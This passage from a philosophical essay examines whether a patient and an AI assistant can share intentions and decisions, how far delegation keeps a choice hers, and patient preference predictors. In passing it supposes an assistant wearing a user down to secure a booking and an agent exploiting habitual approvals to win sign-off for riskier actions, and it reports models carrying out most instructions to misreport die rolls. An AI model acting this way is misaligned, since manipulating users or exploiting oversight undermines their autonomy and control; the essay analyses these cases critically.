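- Each intends the trip to come about partly through the other's intention. Someone who planned to get her companion there in the boot of a car would not meet this condition.
- Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other along the way.
- Other things equal, each will keep the intention if, and only if, the other does. Perhaps the trip would be no fun alone, or they need each other's help, or they have exchanged promises.
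- All this is out in the open, in the sense that each has evidence of it.

Bratman argues that each traveller can intend the joint trip, even though she controls only herself, because she can be confident that the other will carry on if she does. The other still controls his own plans, and the two don't need the same reasons for going. Bratman offers his conditions as sufficient but not necessary, and allows that other psychological mechanisms might play the same role. Failing one of these conditions therefore wouldn't show that an AI system is incapable of acting with anyone.

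Gilbert thinks that people who act together make a joint commitment, which turns them into a "plural subject" and makes each answerable to the other for doing her part. If one traveller deliberately misses the plane while still sharing the intention, Bratman can call her irrational, but Gilbert can add that she has let her companion down. Bratman accepts that such obligations are common, but doubts that every shared intention creates them. He mentions two possible exceptions, a walk together that lasts only a moment and a shared plan to do something immoral.

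In *Three strategies for shared intention*, Butterfill (2025) doubts that philosophers have to choose a single theory of shared intention, partly because people can try to live up to a theory about themselves. Suppose two people are convinced that one intention to cook dinner belongs to both of them. They may hold themselves to whatever they think this implies, so the belief can shape how they behave even if it is false.

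The patient could do the same with her assistant. If she believes "we" settled on the operation in March, she may feel she owes the assistant an explanation before she changes her mind. Her husband might deserve one, because he has arranged time off work to look after her, but the assistant has given up nothing. If she treated its agreement as binding, she would lose some of her freedom to reconsider, and nobody would gain.

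### Deciding together

People can carry out a plan together even if only one of them chose it. Andrea Westlund's *Deciding Together* is about joint deliberation, which it treats as a special kind of shared activity in which people accept considerations as reasons for them as a pair. When a husband and wife consider buying a house, his long drive to work can become a reason for both of them not to buy it, even though she would never make the drive. Westlund adds that it matters to each of them why the other accepts such a reason. They want their reasons to fit a relationship in which each cares about the other, not only about what the other can provide. A wife who objected to the drive only because a tired husband earns less would not be deliberating with him in this sense.

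Many ordinary agreements do not meet this demanding standard. *Joint Practical Deliberation* (de Kenessey 2017) covers those as well, by treating promises, requests and even commands as moves in deciding together. People can jointly decide what only one of them will do, as when two campers decide that one will gather the kindling. So a couple can jointly decide that one of them will have an operation.

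De Kenessey distinguishes two procedures. Under "propose-and-ratify", a proposal takes effect only if the other person accepts it. Under "propose-and-challenge", it takes effect unless the other person objects, which gives more power to whoever makes the proposals. People sometimes have good reason to give someone that power, for instance when they need one person to direct the unloading of a removal van.

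An assistant can use either procedure, and the patient may hardly notice which. If it asks, "Shall I ask the surgeon for a date?", it needs her answer before it can act. If it says, "I'll ask the surgeon for a date on Friday unless you'd rather I didn't," it will go ahead if she says nothing, and she may say nothing because she is having a bad week. If the assistant makes most of the proposals and they take effect by default, it is leading, even if it sounds deferential. De Kenessey also holds that joint deliberation cannot require anyone to give up her own rationality or autonomy, and that a decision is not really joint if one person obtains it by deceiving or coercing the other.

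### Having a say

Even when two people decide together, each seems to lose some self-government. If they need each other's agreement, neither can settle the matter alone. Critics use the same reasoning to deny that democracy makes citizens autonomous. They argue that a choice is autonomous when it is up to the person who makes it, whereas a citizen only has a say in what everyone decides. Lovett and Zuehl reply to two versions of this objection in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*.

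In one version, no voter seems to bring about the result of an election, because a single vote almost never changes it. Lovett and Zuehl answer that this view of causation is too narrow, and that a vote for the winner is one of many partial causes of the victory, even if the winner would have won without it.

The other version is about control. Lovett and Zuehl concede that no citizen controls the state, but they deny that being the author of something always requires individual control. Someone who chooses a colour for her house and paints it herself is the sole author of its colour. If she and another resident decide on blue and each paint part of the house, the colour expresses an intention they share, and they are its joint authors. Lovett and Zuehl adapt their conditions for a shared intention from Bratman. Each person aims at their doing it together and has a plan for her own part that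 is compatible with the others' plans, and most are disposed to do their part if they think enough of the others will.

Some things are up to *us*, and a person can govern herself by taking part in them. In a jazz quartet, the clarinettist changes tempo when the drummer does, but she is no less an author of the music. This is a good reply to the claim that a thing is not up to a person to the extent that it is up to something else.

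The patient's assistant has no stake in the operation, since it will not undergo it or live with the complications. That alone does not rule it out as a joint author of her decision, because Lovett and Zuehl's conditions do not mention stakes, and an architect can be joint author of a house she will never live in. But the reasons for valuing joint authorship in politics are largely absent here. Citizens have to live under the same laws, and no law can express the separate intentions of all of them. The patient does not share her body with the assistant, and it has no life of its own that her choice must accommodate. Lovett and Zuehl say that authorship does seem to require some individual control in private matters, such as marriage and career. If she gave the assistant an equal say over the operation, she would lose some of that control without settling any conflict between two people's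 claims.

A married person may gladly share private decisions, but she shares them with someone whose life is bound up with hers and who is also an author of those decisions. Lovett and Zuehl say that a jointly authored result must express its authors' authentic intentions, which excludes convictions that someone has manipulated them into holding. If the assistant has no such intentions, neither it nor the person is the author of its part of the decision.

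Lovett and Zuehl imagine a reliable deity who provides an algorithm that takes in a society's current conditions and produces perfectly just laws. Replacing the legislature with it might be worthwhile, and no citizen would have power over any other. Still, Lovett and Zuehl think citizens would lose something valuable, because they would no longer be making their own laws. Likewise, if the assistant had an equal vote, the patient might get an excellent decision but have less part in making it than if she had used the assistant's advice and decided alone.

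### Testing the assistant

Suppose that in April the patient and her AI assistant agree to choose a treatment by the end of June. She will keep a diary of her symptoms. The assistant will collect nearby hospitals' results for the operation and draft questions for the surgeon. This looks a good deal like a shared plan, so the conditions for shared plans between people are a useful comparison.

The assistant does best at responding to her. When she misses a week of the diary, it can cut the daily entry to one question, and when the surgeon goes on leave, it can move the deadline. But the strangers on the pavement respond to each other too. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports something comparable among AI agents working on tasks that depended on each other. The agents had access to a memory store, which their instructions described as being for their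 own convenience. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano always left an intermediate result there, Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 9 of 50 trials, and Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in none of 100. All four models read a partner's result if there was one. Some agents thus coordinated without being told that the store was shared, but the paper emphasizes that its measure does not show that they intended to.

Bratman's condition about the car boot is harder to check. The assistant meets it if it aims for the patient to reach her own decision. It fails if wearing her down until she agreed to a date would serve its aim equally well. An assistant with either aim could send the same helpful messages for weeks, and the difference might show only when she hesitated. If the company had trained the assistant to increase the number of users who complete a booking, its conduct would be closer to forcing someone into the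 boot than to sharing a trip.

The assistant's plan depends on the patient's more than hers depends on its. If she gives up, the assistant has nothing left to do, but if the company withdraws the assistant, she still has to choose a treatment. She can also change its plan with one message, whereas it has to persuade her to change hers. Bratman mentions special cases in which one person can control what another does and so can simply intend that he do it. So far as the assistant does what she tells it, she is more like the person in control in these cases than like a traveller who has to trust her companion.

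Their plans seem open to each other, because she can read the assistant's plan and it can read her diary. But a written plan is good evidence of the assistant's aims only if it matches what the assistant goes on to do, and a change of model in May could make the plan from April poor evidence.

*Acting with AI* (2026) uses Bratman's conditions to work out who should be liable when AI agents cause harm. It argues that current systems don't intend anything, form no "we-intentions", have no commitments and cannot take part in genuine common knowledge. In its view, they create a "functional illusion" of shared activity, which becomes dangerous when the user needs the mutual commitment that real cooperation would involve.

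Bratman's account does not clearly support this denial. He characterises intentions largely by what they do: they lead an agent to work out means, rule out incompatible options and resist reconsidering. An AI agent that pursues a task for hours has states that function largely in this way. Anyone who thinks that real intentions require more, such as consciousness, needs an argument beyond Bratman's conditions.

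The assistant fits Gilbert's and Westlund's accounts much less well. If it stops collecting results without warning, the patient can complain and it can apologise, but she cannot hold it to its word, and any claim she has is against the company. Mutual concern is also missing, unless the assistant cares about her and is something she could care about for its own sake.

Most importantly for their decision, the assistant has no reasons of its own to pool with the patient's. It can treat her dread of cancelling on friends as a reason against staying on the drugs. But the husband's drive became a reason for the couple because they share a life, which gave his wife cause to count it as hers. The assistant has no life of its own to share with the patient, so "reasons for us" would just be reasons for her.

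### Between a tool and a colleague

Some philosophers distinguish grades of partnership rather than answering yes or no. In *Interacting with Machines*, Schmidt and Loidolt (2023) ask whether the person and the machine share a goal and whether people have fully anticipated what the machine might do.

| Kind of interaction | Shared goal | What the machine may do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | No | Fully or partly predictable | A virus scanner that pauses when the user needs the computer's memory |
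| Collaboration | Yes, and a human defines it | Only what people anticipated and programmed | A care robot that follows a program |
| Cooperation | Yes, and a human defines it | Things that nobody anticipated | A rover that finds its own way across an unknown planet |
| Social partnership | Possible in any of these forms | The partners are conscious agents, broadly on a par | Two people working towards a common goal |

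Schmidt and Loidolt imagine a solar-powered rover that keeps choosing a winding route through the shade. When scientists try to steer it into the sun, it warns them that this is not the best route, and they let it carry on. Months later they discover energy fields that would have drained its power in the sunlight. Schmidt and Loidolt think such a machine can contribute to a new understanding of the world, but only blindly, because only the scientists grasp what the discovery means. By their definitions, a conversation with a language model can also be cooperation, since its makers do not anticipate everything it will say.

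They hold that only conscious agents can be full partners. They argue that a partner can betray you because you expect him to treat you, at least sometimes, as more than a means to his goals. You owe him the same, so a partner must be something you can treat as an end in itself. Whether a machine qualifies depends on what it is, however warmly the user feels toward it. They also argue that robotics researchers rely on theories like Bratman's because these are the easiest to express as information processing, whereas theories that emphasise commitment or shared feeling seem to require experience. In their view, people truly share an intention only if each has their own interest in the goal. They do not rule out that a future machine could meet these conditions.

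For the patient's decision, the point about interests matters most. When partners who disagree compromise, each gives up something they wanted. When the assistant drops its preference for surgery because she objects, it makes no sacrifice that she needs to consider or make up for. Consciousness would not by itself make the assistant her partner, because a conscious stranger with no interest in her life would not be her partner either.

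Strasser and Wilby think the usual standards for joint action are too high. In *The AI-Stance*, they respond to Donald Davidson's view that nobody can intend anything without a whole network of beliefs. To intend to pour a cup of coffee, for instance, one must believe that coffee is a liquid. They point to evidence that infants and animals take part in joint actions. They also respond to John Searle's view that real intentions are biological, suggesting that biological agency may be only one of several possible kinds. They therefore propose a category between using a tool and working with a colleague, called minimal joint action, in which the machine has to meet fewer conditions than the person.

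They recommend treating such a machine as fully rational about means but unable to reason about ends. It may be so good at finding means that the patient can leave that task to it. This division of labour would be attractive to her because she would still decide every question about what matters to her.

That picture, published in 2023, no longer fits the assistants people use. Strasser and Wilby thought that comparing and reconsidering ends would require artificial general intelligence, which they did not expect soon. An assistant can now ask the patient whether she most wants to be free of symptoms or to be someone her friends can count on, point out that these might favour different treatments, and argue for one of them. It is debatable whether it is evaluating her ends or only producing the words of an evaluation, but either way it can influence them, unlike a machine that cannot discuss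 ends. This strengthens the case both for regarding it as more than a tool and for monitoring it. Strasser and Wilby's observation that the machine's own goals come from its designers and users has held up better.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current AI systems lack even the basic agency of a bacterium. Some of their reasons are out of date. They describe language models as systems that react to prompts and cannot learn from experience as it happens or adapt to new contexts. An agent that keeps notes between sessions, notices that a step has failed and tries another approach does not fit this description, even if its underlying network does not change while it works.

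Formosa and colleagues also make an argument that does not depend on those limits. An AI system's values come from training, and they argue that it cannot critically revise them. They compare such systems to people raised under strongly oppressive socialisation. The assistant can write a critique of its own values, but that does not give it the power to adopt different ones. If Formosa and colleagues are right, the assistant does not meet the authenticity condition and would be a poor candidate for joint authorship, however capable it became.

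In *Conceptualizing Agency*, Zhang and Varshney base their objection on mutual recognition. An actor who doesn't know why the playwright wants a pause can still explain what she is doing by deferring to him, since he knows. This works because each understands what they are doing together and knows that the other does too. The philosopher Sebastian Rödl calls this "consciousness of consciousness". If the playwright uses an AI voice instead and someone asks why it paused, he may only be able to say that this is how it came out. Zhang and Varshney argue that even if the AI modeled his mind perfectly, he would still have nobody to share the work with.

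Their example combines two problems. The first is that the playwright cannot explain the pause. This has become less serious, because he can ask the system for a reason, test it against the scene and have the line read differently. The reason may not be what caused the pause, but he can still judge whether it is a good one. The second problem is that no other conscious being is involved, which better explanations would not change. This implies that he is working alone, but not that he has lost control of his play. He is still making the choice if he keeps the pause because he sees what it does for the scene.

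In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology to argue that agency is a status people give one another, closely tied to holding each other to account. They reject the search for agency inside the machine and argue that it makes no sense to say a model has more of it than last year's. On this view, calling an AI system a "partner" has social consequences. They warn that companies benefit when the public regards AI systems as agents, because blame can then fall on the system instead of its developers. A patient who regretted an operation she had decided on with an AI system might tell herself that "we" had made a mistake, and never ask who had designed the system.

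Schmidt and Loidolt would object that partnership depends on what the parties are, not just on what people call them. But for now the two views have similar practical implications for the patient, because calling the assistant her partner does not give her anyone who can answer to her for the decision.

### Shared autonomy as care

Parks (2025), in *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, uses "shared autonomy" for arrangements that combine a machine's computing power with human attentiveness and with some person or institution that can answer to those affected. Engineers use the term for blended commands. Parks's meaning does not require the machine to be a partner. The account draws on the feminist ethics of care, particularly Joan Tronto's four phases: someone notices a need, someone takes responsibility for it, someone competent meets it, and the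 person in need can respond.

In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its software detected her six seconds before impact but reclassified her several times. The design left emergency braking to a safety driver, who was not paying enough attention. An engineer could describe how the car and the driver divided control, but Parks objects that nobody in the arrangement noticed a person in danger, so the first phase of care had already failed.

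Parks contrasts two kinds of social robot to show that similar technology can support care or displace it. QT, a child-sized robot, helps therapists work with autistic children. The therapist stays in the room, adjusts what the robot does when a child fidgets or looks away, and ends each session with practice between people. Companies sell other robots to adults as friends who are always available. These robots collect signs of a user's mood, but nobody is there to notice or apologise if she becomes lonelier.

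Parks concludes that AI should be a "care prosthesis", which extends a carer's abilities without taking over the relationship. She proposes testing this by asking whether the caring interaction could still take place without the AI, even if it were slower or less precise. If it could not, the AI is becoming a substitute. For example, if the patient's doctor has read only the assistant's summaries for a year, he might have no idea what she dreads about surgery without the assistant. The test would then rightly indicate that the assistant is becoming a substitute.

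However, the test gives the wrong answer for people who cannot take part without a device. If a paralysed man speaks through an eye-tracking computer, removing it would end his conversations with his carers, even though it doesn't replace any of them. A better test would be whether someone is attending to him while the device is working. Silvers and Francis's mental prosthesis was supposed to do the thinking of the person who needs help, whereas Parks's extends the attention of the people who help.

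Parks therefore describes conditions that support self-government more than self-government itself. Attentive, competent and accountable carers could still overrule the patient for her own good. To protect her decision, the account also needs a requirement about who has the final say.

### One agent with several members

Perhaps the patient and her assistant could form a single agent without being partners. Courts and companies make decisions that nobody attributes to any one member. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group is an agent in its own right if it forms judgements about how things are, has goals, and acts on its judgements to achieve those goals. It must also be reasonably rational, with consistent judgements and actions that fit them. These conditions don't require the group to have feelings of its own or its members to care about one another.

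*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) argues that people and AI systems can form such agents, which it calls "functional hybrid collective agents". It proposes three criteria:

- Goal alignment: the AI system's objectives fit the core values of the people involved.
- Functional complementarity: each side contributes abilities that the other lacks. A doctor understands a patient's circumstances, for example, and an AI system finds patterns in large numbers of scans.
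- Stable interactivity: the two keep adjusting to each other, reliably and over time.

The paper adds that a doctor and an AI system form one agent only if continuous feedback in both directions integrates their reasoning. If they each make a diagnosis and then compare notes, they are still separate, even if their diagnoses are similar. This stricter requirement is meant to exclude search engines and so avoid cognitive bloat. In reply to the objection that AI systems cannot really understand people, the paper argues that mutual adjustment is enough for a group to act as one, even if its members share no experience. For example, a radiologist learns how reliable the system's confidence levels are, and the system improves with her feedback.

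If this is right, a group agent could include the assistant even though it has no stake and no feelings. But the paper's claim that the group's intentions cannot be reduced to those of its members is hard to reconcile with its claim that the human members keep control of the group's goals. If the patient controls the goals, calling her and the assistant a new agent adds little to saying that she uses the assistant well. If the goals arise from their interaction and can differ from hers, it is doubtful that she controls them.

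In one of the paper's examples, a hiring committee uses an AI system that learned from biased records. The members gradually stop questioning its ratings, and the committee discriminates more than its members would have using their own judgement. The paper treats this bias as a real property of the hybrid system. That may be correct, but then a group can meet a theory's conditions for agency while its members act less and less on their own values.

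### A vote on the operation

Suppose the patient and two AI systems form a group that chooses her treatment by majority vote. They agree that she should have the operation if, and only if, it will probably help and its recovery period is acceptable to her. They judge these premises as follows:

| | Operation will probably help | Recovery is acceptable to her | Operate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Yes | No | No |
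| System A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System B | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise while a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit use cases with this structure to argue that a group cannot reliably be a rational agent if it adopts the majority view on every question. It needs a procedure that will sometimes override the majority view on a particular question.

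Groups commonly vote on the premises and let the conclusion follow. This group would then decide to operate, although only System A accepts both premises and the patient has said that she cannot accept the recovery period. The systems would have outvoted her on what she can accept. Their votes on that premise are at best predictions of her judgement, and her own vote shows that those predictions are wrong.

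The group did nothing wrong as an agent, since it formed consistent judgements, drew the right conclusion and acted on it. If a group governs itself by acting on its own judgements, this one does, but its autonomy overrides the patient's, because she has an operation that she rejected. Lovett and Zuehl similarly object to basing the value of democracy on the autonomy of a group agent called "The People". They argue that the group's will is distinct from its citizens' wills, and that it is mysterious how its autonomy would serve theirs.

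When a person and two AI systems vote as a group, whoever supplies both systems controls two of the three votes. If both systems run on the same underlying model, they are likely to make the same mistakes, so the second system's vote adds little evidence but still counts in full.

The group could vote only on whether to operate. That would give the patient the result she wants here, but only because System B happens to vote the same way for a different reason. If new data led System B to conclude that the operation would help, both systems would vote to operate, outvoting her.

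It would be more sensible to let her alone decide whether the recovery period is acceptable. The group would then not operate in the case above. But in another case she might find the recovery acceptable and doubt, after years of living with the disease, that surgery would help, while both systems think it would. The group would vote two to one that surgery would help and accept the recovery period on her authority, so it would again operate against her judgement.

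The patient needs a veto over the operation itself to rule out one she does not want, and the requirement of consent already gives patients that veto. The group could then conclude that it should operate but not do so because she refuses. This would make it a less autonomous agent, since it could not always act on its own conclusions. The veto would protect her only from treatments she rejects. If she wanted the operation and both systems thought it would not help, they could still outvote her.

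## Is a decision handed to an AI agent still the person's own?

A patient who votes alongside two AI systems at least takes part in choosing her treatment. If she instead delegates the choice to an AI assistant, it picks and books a treatment, and she never decides between the operation and the drugs. People often leave decisions to accountants, spouses and travel agents and are usually still considered to be running their own lives, even though delegating a choice like hers looks like a loss of self-government.

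### Choosing to defer

Gerald Dworkin denied that autonomous people must make up their own minds about everything. A person can decide how far to rely on her own judgement, and someone with good reason to follow her doctor's orders may govern herself by following them. Dworkin also discussed Ulysses, who wanted to sail past the Sirens although their song lured sailors onto the rocks. Ulysses told his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he later ordered them to untie him. While the song lasted, he struggled against the ropes and had no control over the ship. Untying him would have given him more freedom of movement but ruined the plan he had made for himself.

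The patient could do something similar. She knows her fear of surgery is worst at night, so one calm afternoon she tells the assistant that if she asks after ten in the evening to cancel the operation, it should not act on the request but raise it with her again at breakfast.

In *AI4People*, a set of ethical principles for AI in Europe, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) argue for what they call "meta-autonomy". People should keep the power to decide which decisions to make themselves, and may give up others when a benefit such as efficacy outweighs the loss of control. They should still be able to override any decision they delegate, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot.

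Ulysses's arrangement would fail this test, because it worked only if he could not override it. Floridi and colleagues do approve of milder forms of self-binding, such as setting an alarm clock or not buying chocolate after deciding to diet. Ulysses's arrangement was acceptable because it was so narrow. The crew had one simple job, Ulysses knew exactly what they would do and why his later orders would be unreliable, and they could untie him once the ship had passed the island. An instruction to ignore the patient whenever she has doubts about surgery would be much broader. It would apply both when she panics and when she has read something new about the complication. Making her wait until breakfast protects her from the panic but still lets her act on second thoughts. The delay also binds only the assistant, since the surgeon still needs her consent on the day.

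Floridi and colleagues say that we must know how an AI system would act in our place before choosing whether to let it decide. The patient doesn't need to understand neural networks, but she does need a fair idea of which treatment the assistant would pick in the situations she cares about. She could get one by describing a few imaginary patients to it and seeing what it picks for them. She must also be able to take the decision back while that still makes a difference, which for an operation means before it starts.

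Finally, she needs enough judgement to know when to take the decision back. If she stops following her illness because the assistant follows it for her, she may still have every right to intervene but never see a reason to. John Stuart Mill argued that people are not free to sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that was supposed to justify it. Delegation would have a milder form of the same problem if it wore away the patient's ability to judge it.

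### Mandates, approvals and off-switches

An AI agent acts under a mandate, a revocable authorisation that sets out what the agent may do on someone's behalf. The patient's mandate might read: "You may read my diary and the hospital's booking page. You may hold an appointment for two days, but ask me before confirming it. Don't send my records to anyone. This ends on 30 September." The mandate has a scope, an approval point and an expiry date, and she can withdraw it before it expires.

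*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by the role they leave to the user. The paper uses "autonomy" to mean machine autonomy. The last column applies the paper's levels to the patient.

| Level | User's role | What the user can do | The patient's treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and decides, with help on request | She compares surgeons, and the assistant summarises the pages she opens |
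| 2 | Collaborator | Divides the work with the agent, edits its output, takes over at any time | She talks to the surgeons while it collects hospital results, and she corrects its list |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback, but may be unable to take over | It asks what would make recovery bearable and plans around her answer |
| 4 | Approver | Supplies missing information and signs off on important actions | It picks a surgeon and a date and asks her to confirm |
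| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off | She finds the appointment in her calendar |

An agent's level of autonomy does not depend on how capable it is. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step, or let one that only does sums run unattended. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, and that a change to its model or tools should void the certificate. That would catch the overnight change of model that the patient could not detect herself.

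The step from consultant to approver may matter more for a person's values than the step from approver to observer. In an example from Feng and colleagues, an agent prepares a report on the economic effects of AI. At level 3, where the user is a consultant, the agent may ask what she wants from the report. At level 4, where she is an approver, it chooses a casual, bulleted format and asks her to confirm, offering alternatives only if she refuses. She has a say both times, but at level 4 the agent has already framed the choice. Users may also start approving things without reading them, and Feng and colleagues warn that an agent with its own aims could exploit this to win approval for increasingly risky actions.

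Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, classifies agents by whom they act for instead of by how closely anyone watches them. An *autonomous* agent is under nobody's mandate, even if its goals originally came from outside, like a program that learns a game by playing against itself. A *delegated* agent acts for someone else within limits, like a coding agent that finishes a task for a developer. A *symbiotic* agent is a delegated agent whose mandate continues from task to task. It tracks the person's situation, estimates how she is doing and adapts its help to her. So an agent that books the patient's operation without supervision is at Feng's level 5, but Ferreira would still call it delegated, because it acts on the patient's authority, which she can withdraw.

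Revoking an agent's mandate ends its authority to act for the patient but doesn't stop it from running, as a shutdown would. Ferreira points out that different parties may hold these two powers. The patient can revoke the mandate, but the company that runs the assistant can shut it down. If she revokes the mandate and the company's software takes an hour to register the change, the assistant could still confirm a date in her name during that hour.

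A standing mandate, unlike a single task, also leaves the assistant to judge what is worth an interruption, what can wait and what it should leave alone. Ferreira imagines an assistant that simultaneously notices a critical warning from a system at work, a burst of family messages about a school event, and an alert that its user has not moved for hours. The warning should probably come first, but not if the messages said that a child was on the way to hospital. The assistant has to judge the order because the signals themselves don't settle it. *Behind the Paper*, an author's summary of a 2026 article on people and AI agents, treats initiative and the scope of an agent's decisions as separate dimensions of delegation. The patient's assistant might have no power to decide anything about her treatment, but its choice of what to bring to her attention could still determine which decisions she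 gets round to making.

### A standing instruction

Suppose the patient tells the assistant, "If things get bad enough, book the operation." Over the next twelve weeks, her diary records exhaustion in five weeks and cancelled plans in two. The assistant interprets "bad enough" as more than one bad week in three. It books the operation if it counts the weeks in which she was exhausted (5/12, or 42%), but waits if it counts only those in which she let somebody down by cancelling plans (2/12, or 17%).

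Whether to count cancellations or exhaustion depends on which she minds more, not on any medical fact. She once told the assistant that she could live with being tired but not with cancelling on people. If the assistant found its note of this, it would count cancellations, but otherwise it might count exhaustion, as a doctor's questionnaire would, and book an operation because of something she had decided to put up with. The assistant also chose the figure of one week in three.

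Asking a person to approve a decision may not be enough to keep it hers. If the assistant writes, "Five of your last twelve weeks were bad. Shall I book?", she can refuse, but the assistant has presented its own definition of a bad week as a fact about her life. It would be better to ask earlier, "I'm taking a bad week to mean one when you were exhausted. Is that right?" She can then decide what counts as a bad week before anything depends on the answer.

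She could instead write a rule: book if illness makes me cancel plans in more than four weeks out of twelve. Then she has made the decision herself, in advance, and the assistant only checks whether the condition is met. But such a rule is rigid. A bad run of flu could trigger it, and it would still apply if a promising new drug appeared. Most instructions will therefore leave gaps, many of them harmless. If she doesn't care which weekday she has the operation, she loses no self-government when the assistant picks Tuesday. She might even leave the threshold open on purpose, because she knows she always underestimates how ill she is. That would be the kind of deference Dworkin defended. Her self-government is reduced when she hands over a question of value without noticing that there was one.

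### Rules, examples and goals

People sometimes seem to prefer not to notice what a machine does on their behalf. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) varied how precisely people had to instruct a machine that could cheat for them. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported, so reporting a 1 as a 6 earned five extra cents. In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reporting in one of three ways. In the second, 801 people chose whether to delegate, and about half did. The two studies had almost the same results.

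| Method | What the person specified | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | Each report | 95% |
| Explicit rules | Which number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Example data | One of three sets of past reports: honest, partly dishonest or always six | about 50% |
| Broad goal | A dial with seven settings, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

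People who used the dial left much more of the decision to the program than people who wrote rules. Someone who wrote dishonest rules had to spell out each lie, for example that the machine should report every 1 as a 6. Someone who used the dial chose only how much to favour profit. The ten rolls added up to 35, and the dial set a target somewhere between 35 and the maximum of 60. The program then picked rolls at random and altered them until the total matched, so the user controlled roughly how much dishonesty there would be but not which reports would be false.

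Part of the gap may come from the dial. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have been honest 14% of the time, close to the actual figure. But the result held when Köbis and colleagues relabelled the ends of the dial to make explicit how far it prioritised profit, so confusion about the labels is unlikely to explain it. They think vague instructions make cheating easier because people can get the benefit without telling the machine, or themselves, how to cheat.

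Since the methods were assigned at random, most of those who turned the dial towards profit would presumably have written honest rules if asked for rules. It is hard to say which behaviour reflected their values. Perhaps they wanted the money and the dial let them admit it. Or perhaps they would have rejected the lies if confronted with them, in which case the machine acted on a desire they did not endorse. Either way, an outcome that matches a person's instruction is weak evidence that she decided on it.

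When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter said they had asked for some cheating, similar to the result with explicit rules. The wording could be indirect. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the machine to do what it thought was right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

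In the die task, people asked human helpers to cheat about as often as they asked machines. Across this task and a similar one about declaring income for tax, the human helpers carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The language models carried out roughly 60% to 95%. These rates may no longer hold, because the four models tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) are well behind current ones. The most effective remedy was to add an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of each user's instructions, which is impractical when nobody knows in advance what users will ask for.

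When a machine obeys an order, the decision stays with the person who gave it. A human helper who refuses puts his own judgement in place of hers, but his objection also makes her say whether she really means it. An AI agent that is about to make false reports for her could do the same without refusing, by describing the reports and asking her to confirm them.

Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) studied a game in which everyone risks losing unless the group contributes enough, and found that people who delegated to artificial agents acted more for the common good. Deciding in advance may help because it stops players from reacting to each other's stinginess during play.

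### When the person can no longer decide

A 26-year-old woman, called S in the literature, has a cardiac arrest at home and suffers severe brain damage. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state, kept alive by a feeding tube. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

The usual standard is substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that others should act on the answer. In a systematic review that the paper cites, families got the factual question wrong about a third of the time. In the 2010s Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would estimate a patient's wishes from surveys of people of similar age, sex and background. Critics objected that what most young women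 would want is not one of S's own reasons.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, responded with a personalised version, the P4. They would further train a language model on text by or about the patient. This could include her emails, posts and medical records, transcripts of her talks with doctors, and her answers to exercises that required her to trade one good against another. Developers could give medical material more weight by repeating it more often in training. The P4 would then predict which treatment she would want, how she would want others to make the decision (for instance, how much say to give her family), and how strongly she would feel about each.

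Nobody has yet tested the full proposal, but researchers have built parts of it. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Its three models drew on demographic data, information likely to be in medical records, and richer personal information. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6%. Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports about 70% accuracy for GPT-4 when it was given samples of a patient's other choices. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then levelled off.

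A team in Singapore is developing the P4 as a "co-pilot" that learns a person's priorities from structured scenarios and shows which values lie behind each suggestion. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* page reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. That figure is not directly comparable with the others. For example, if participants saw a suggestion before they answered, it may have persuaded some of them to agree.

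In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that better accuracy would not justify using a P4. If S once wrote to a friend that she would never want to live on a feeding tube, her family should read the message, with its date and context, and judge whether she was serious. Training a model on the message discards that context. If she wrote nothing relevant, the model's output will reflect patterns in the general population while sounding like her. Marchegiani instead proposes software that searches a patient's records and shows, word for word, the passages for and against a treatment.

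This is a sensible safeguard, but the dilemma leaves out the cases in between. S may have left hundreds of small hints about dependence, risk and religion, none of them decisive alone. A model might combine them better than a grieving family could, but the family would have no way to tell its prediction from a guess written in her style. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, suggest that a P4 could cite its evidence, such as an old email about a friend's father who could not communicate after a stroke. Relatives could check that the email exists, but not that the prediction was based on it.

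### Does a correct prediction respect autonomy?

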